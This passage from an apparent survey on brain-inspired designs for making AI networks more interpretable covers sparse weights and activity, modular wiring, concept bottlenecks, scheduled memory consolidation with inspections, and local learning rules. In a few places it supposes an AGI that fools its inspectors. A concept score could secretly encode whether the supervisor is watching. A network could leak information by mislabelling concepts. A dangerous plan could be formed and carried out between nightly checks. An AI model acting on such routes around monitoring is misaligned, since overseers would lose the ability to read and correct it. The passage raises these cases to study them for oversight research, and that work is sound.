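Some units also changed roles once the search removed their neighbours. One appeared to classify questions in the small circuit but did not in the full model. On another task, the full model was right 81% of the time on a kind of sentence that the search had not used, while many of the extracted circuits were almost always wrong.

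Drori set removed units to zero, which is harsher than setting them to their average as Gao and colleagues did, and thinks this may have made the circuits less faithful. The results are stronger evidence against the search method than against sparse training itself. An inspector would still need to test any extracted circuit against the full network, because a small and sensible-looking circuit could misrepresent what the network does.

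In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights instead of extracting circuits. They removed one weight at a time, recorded which predictions changed, and had a language model describe where the weight mattered. To test a description, they restored the weight only in the places it specified. The description passed if this recovered at least 75% of the weight's effect and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%. Descriptions also had to work on new text.

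In a sparse model, 9.6% of nonzero weights had a short description that worked reliably, compared with 1.5% in a dense model with the same architecture. The figure was 15% in the sparse model from Gao and colleagues. Sparse training therefore seems to make individual weights easier to describe, but most nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no such description.

### Sparse activity

Designers can instead limit how many neurons are active at once. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories. Each layer's MLP had 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active could pass on a signal at any moment.

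A language model then wrote a label for each of 100 neurons and used the label to guess which new passages would activate the neuron. Its guesses were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model that predicted text equally well. Random guessing would score 50%. A dense model with as many neurons as the sparse one scored 67%, so most of the improvement came from sparse activity rather than extra width. Half the test passages activated the neuron and half did not, which makes labels for rarely active neurons look more accurate than they would be on ordinary text.

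The sparse model needed eight times as many MLP neurons as the dense model it matched. This overhead could be much smaller than that of sparse weights, but the evidence comes from a five-layer model and a small set of situations.

Such a model can also help researchers check their tools, as Jonas and Kording recommended, because its active units are known. Korznikov and colleagues tested how well transcoders and sparse autoencoders recover each neuron's contribution. Transcoders had an average similarity of 0.71 to the true contributions, compared with 0.47 for sparse autoencoders. When they compressed the sparse layer into a dense one, each dense neuron mixed the contributions of about 150 sparse neurons.

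### Local wiring and modules

Long connections in a brain take up space, use energy and delay signals. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, added a similar cost to artificial networks. Brain-inspired modular training gives each neuron a position and minimises:

prediction error + λ × sum of (connection length × connection strength)

λ sets how much wiring costs. A connection with a strength of 0.5 adds 2 to the sum if its length is 4, but only 0.5 if its length is 1. Every so often, the method also swaps neurons within a layer if this shortens the wiring. A swap carries each neuron's connections with it, so the network's output stays the same.

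In one test, a network that had to calculate two formulas with different inputs split into a separate module for each formula. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell only from 98.5% to 98.0%. Prediction errors on three sets of formulas rose by a factor of 1.3 to 11, though from very low levels.

The modules did not always match functions that a person would name. A network that learned modular arithmetic formed three modules, and removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Each module therefore seems to hold only part of the answer. Liu and colleagues compare the modules to voters, but if each could solve the problem alone, accuracy should have stayed high with the remaining two. Very small changes to the starting weights also produced different wiring, so a map of one network would be a poor guide to another.

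*Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) compared five ways of training a digit classifier. One used an ordinary penalty on connection strength, which encourages sparse wiring but ignores distance. Nainani looked for the neurons that detect circles and measured how far their output differed from the full network's. The difference was 1.27 with modular training, 2.34 with the ordinary penalty and 8.94 with neither. For straight lines, however, the difference was 1.33 with modular training and 1.38 with the ordinary penalty, a gap well within the uncertainty. Much of the benefit may therefore come from sparse wiring rather than its layout. Modular training sped up the search by at most 2%, and swapping neurons raised memory use during training by about half.

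In 2024, Neil Rathi and colleagues applied spatial layout to a language model, TopoLM, by encouraging neighbouring units to respond alike instead of penalising long connections. It formed clusters that responded more to verbs or to nouns, as some areas of the human brain do. An inspector could name such a cluster, but "verbs" is a very broad category, and knowing where a network processes verbs reveals little about its plans.

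### Named bottlenecks and leakage

In a concept bottleneck model, people write a list of named concepts before training. One part of the network scores each concept for a given picture, and another part predicts the answer from those scores alone. To identify a bird, for example, the model might use wing colour and beak shape. If it gets the wing colour wrong, a person can correct that score and see whether the answer changes.

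Pang Wei Koh and colleagues developed the modern version in 2020. In their tests, an ordinary network misidentified about 18% of birds, while bottleneck models misidentified between 20% and 24%. The bottleneck models graded knee X-rays at least as well as the ordinary network did. How much a bottleneck reduces performance therefore depends on whether the listed concepts contain the information the task requires.

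A concept's score can also carry information beyond what its name describes, a problem known as leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes a test by Anita Mahinpei and colleagues in which a model must classify handwritten digits as odd or even using only the concepts "this is a 3" and "this is a 4". If each concept is simply true or false, the model cannot tell the other eight digits apart. Half of those eight are odd, so when all ten digits are equally common, the best possible accuracy is 20% (the 3s and 4s) + 40% (half of the rest) = 60%.

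But the scores are usually probabilities, so they vary even when the answer is clearly no. A 9 might score 0.03 for "this is a 4" because the shapes are similar, while a 0 scores 0.001. A person would read both scores as "not a 4", but the rest of the network can use the difference to distinguish a 9 from a 0.

In an AGI, a score of 0.94 for "helps the supervisor" might mean that the supervisor is watching, and 0.93 that they are not. An inspector would read both as strong signs of helpfulness, so the bottleneck would appear to be working even if the AGI behaved differently in the two cases.

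*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) distinguishes between information that leaks into a concept from the final answer and information that leaks in from other concepts. Its measures of leakage predict how well a model responds when people correct its concepts, so leakage affects editing the model as well as reading it. Rounding every concept score to 0 or 1 removes the small differences between scores, but *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) reports that some leakage remains with binary concepts. For example, if training rewarded the final answer strongly enough, a network might learn to mislabel concepts in a pattern that encodes extra information.

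Another remedy adds a separate path around the bottleneck for information that the list leaves out. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) points out that the contents of that path are hard to interpret. Designs that replace each score with several numbers can be more accurate, but *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that they may leak more. Researchers still disagree about whether leakage always does harm, as the title of *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) suggests.

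Byrnes's proposed dictionary of Thought Assessors would also name an AGI's thoughts, but the AGI could think without using them. A strict bottleneck would force it to use the named concepts, so reading them would reveal more about its thinking, provided no other information leaked through. The bottleneck would also prevent the AGI from using concepts that nobody had listed, which would probably impair an AI that does science much more than one that sorts photographs.

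### Fast and slow memories

An AGI's representations would be easier to track if they changed only at known times. In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain has two learning systems. The hippocampus quickly stores particular experiences, while the cortex learns slowly, partly by replaying those experiences mixed with older ones so that new learning does not erase old knowledge. This gradual transfer is part of what neuroscientists call consolidation.

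Designers could give an AGI a similar pair of memories and inspect it at each transfer:

1. During the day, the slow network stays fixed, and new experiences go into the fast memory.
2. At night, the developers save the slow network and train a copy on a mixture of new and old experiences.
3. They realign their readouts to the new version and look for concepts that have changed.
4. The AGI gets the new version only if it passes their tests.

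At Byrnes's guess of five changes a second, an AGI would make 288,000 changes in 16 hours. If consolidation discarded the trivial ones and combined the rest into 2,880 lasting changes, checking them at five minutes each would take 240 hours, or a day's work for 30 people. Checking every change as it happened would take 1,500 readers.

The fast memory would remain a weak point, because the AGI could form a dangerous plan in the morning and carry it out before the evening's inspection. Readouts fitted to the slow network might still help if the fast memory stored new experiences as combinations of existing concepts, but they would be less useful for a new idea that did not fit those concepts. Longer gaps between transfers would give inspectors more time but make the AGI depend more on its fast memory.

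Researchers have tested the learning half of this design. In 2017, for example, Hanul Shin and colleagues trained a network on new tasks while a second network generated imitations of older examples, which greatly reduced forgetting. They measured performance rather than whether probes kept working, so the evidence on inspection is indirect.

In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes training a language model to make fewer things up, using rewards from a probe that read a frozen copy of the model. Goodfire reports that this worked through billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect made-up claims in the trained model. However, the essay describes the experiment only briefly, and Goodfire has an interest in such results because it sells interpretability work. Goodfire also says that tools becoming outdated during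 training is perhaps the most challenging problem it faces.

Goodfire's essay also shows how inspectors might examine a memory before the slow network learns from it. In one example, a training text contains simple maths problems solved in the style of a pirate. Goodfire calculated which sparse-autoencoder features the training update would affect, and these included maths, pirate speech and unrelated encouraging language. Inspectors could use such a list to reject a memory or look at it more closely. According to Goodfire, simply blocking the update along the pirate directions fails because the model learns the same thing another way.

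Researchers could test the whole schedule by training two copies of an agent on the same experiences, one continuously and the other with nightly consolidation. They would then compare how long the same probes kept working in each copy and how well each agent performed.

### The learning rule

Backpropagation, the usual way to calculate updates for gradient descent, passes information about errors backwards through the whole network. Many neuroscientists doubt that the brain does exactly this. In predictive coding, each layer instead predicts the activity of the layer below. The layers adjust their activity to reduce the prediction errors, and each connection then changes based on signals available at its two ends.

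Using predictive coding does not obviously make what the network learns easier to interpret. In 2017, James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz showed that predictive coding can closely approximate backpropagation's updates under certain conditions. When the two rules make nearly the same changes from the same starting point, they should produce similar features. Other versions of predictive coding might produce different features, but those would not necessarily be easier to name.

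Dmitry Krotov and John Hopfield tested another local rule in 2019. Their hidden units competed to respond to pictures, and many developed connection patterns that looked like digits or pen strokes. The network classified digits about as well as one trained entirely by backpropagation. However, its hidden units also learned without labels, and competition encourages units to specialise. Korznikov and colleagues made neurons more legible by limiting their activity while still using backpropagation, so competition could explain the recognisable patterns even without the local rule.

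These experiments don't isolate the learning rule's effect on legibility. Until researchers vary the rule alone, a more brain-like rule is not a good reason to expect more readable concepts. Mineault and colleagues likewise describe many proposals for using neuroscience in AI safety as still embryonic.

The table sets these choices against the obstacle each might reduce.

| Design choice | Obstacle | Best evidence | Cost |
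|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse connections | Tangled codes | Circuits about 16 times smaller in Gao and colleagues; 9.6% of weights describable, against 1.5%, in Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim | 100 to 1,000 times as much computation |
| Sparse activity | Tangled codes | Neuron labels 87% accurate, against 61%, in Korznikov and colleagues | Eight times as many MLP neurons in a small model |
| Local wiring | Scale, by dividing the network into parts | Visible modules in toy networks in Liu and colleagues; mixed benefits in Nainani | About half as much memory again, slower training and some loss of accuracy |
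| Named bottleneck | Missing labels | Concepts that people can read and correct, but with leakage | Labels for every concept, and often lower accuracy |
| Scheduled consolidation | Change over time | Less forgetting; indirect evidence on probes from Goodfire | Slower lasting learning and regular inspections |
| Local learning rule | None shown | Readable features in a digit classifier, but with competition as a likely cause | Unclear |
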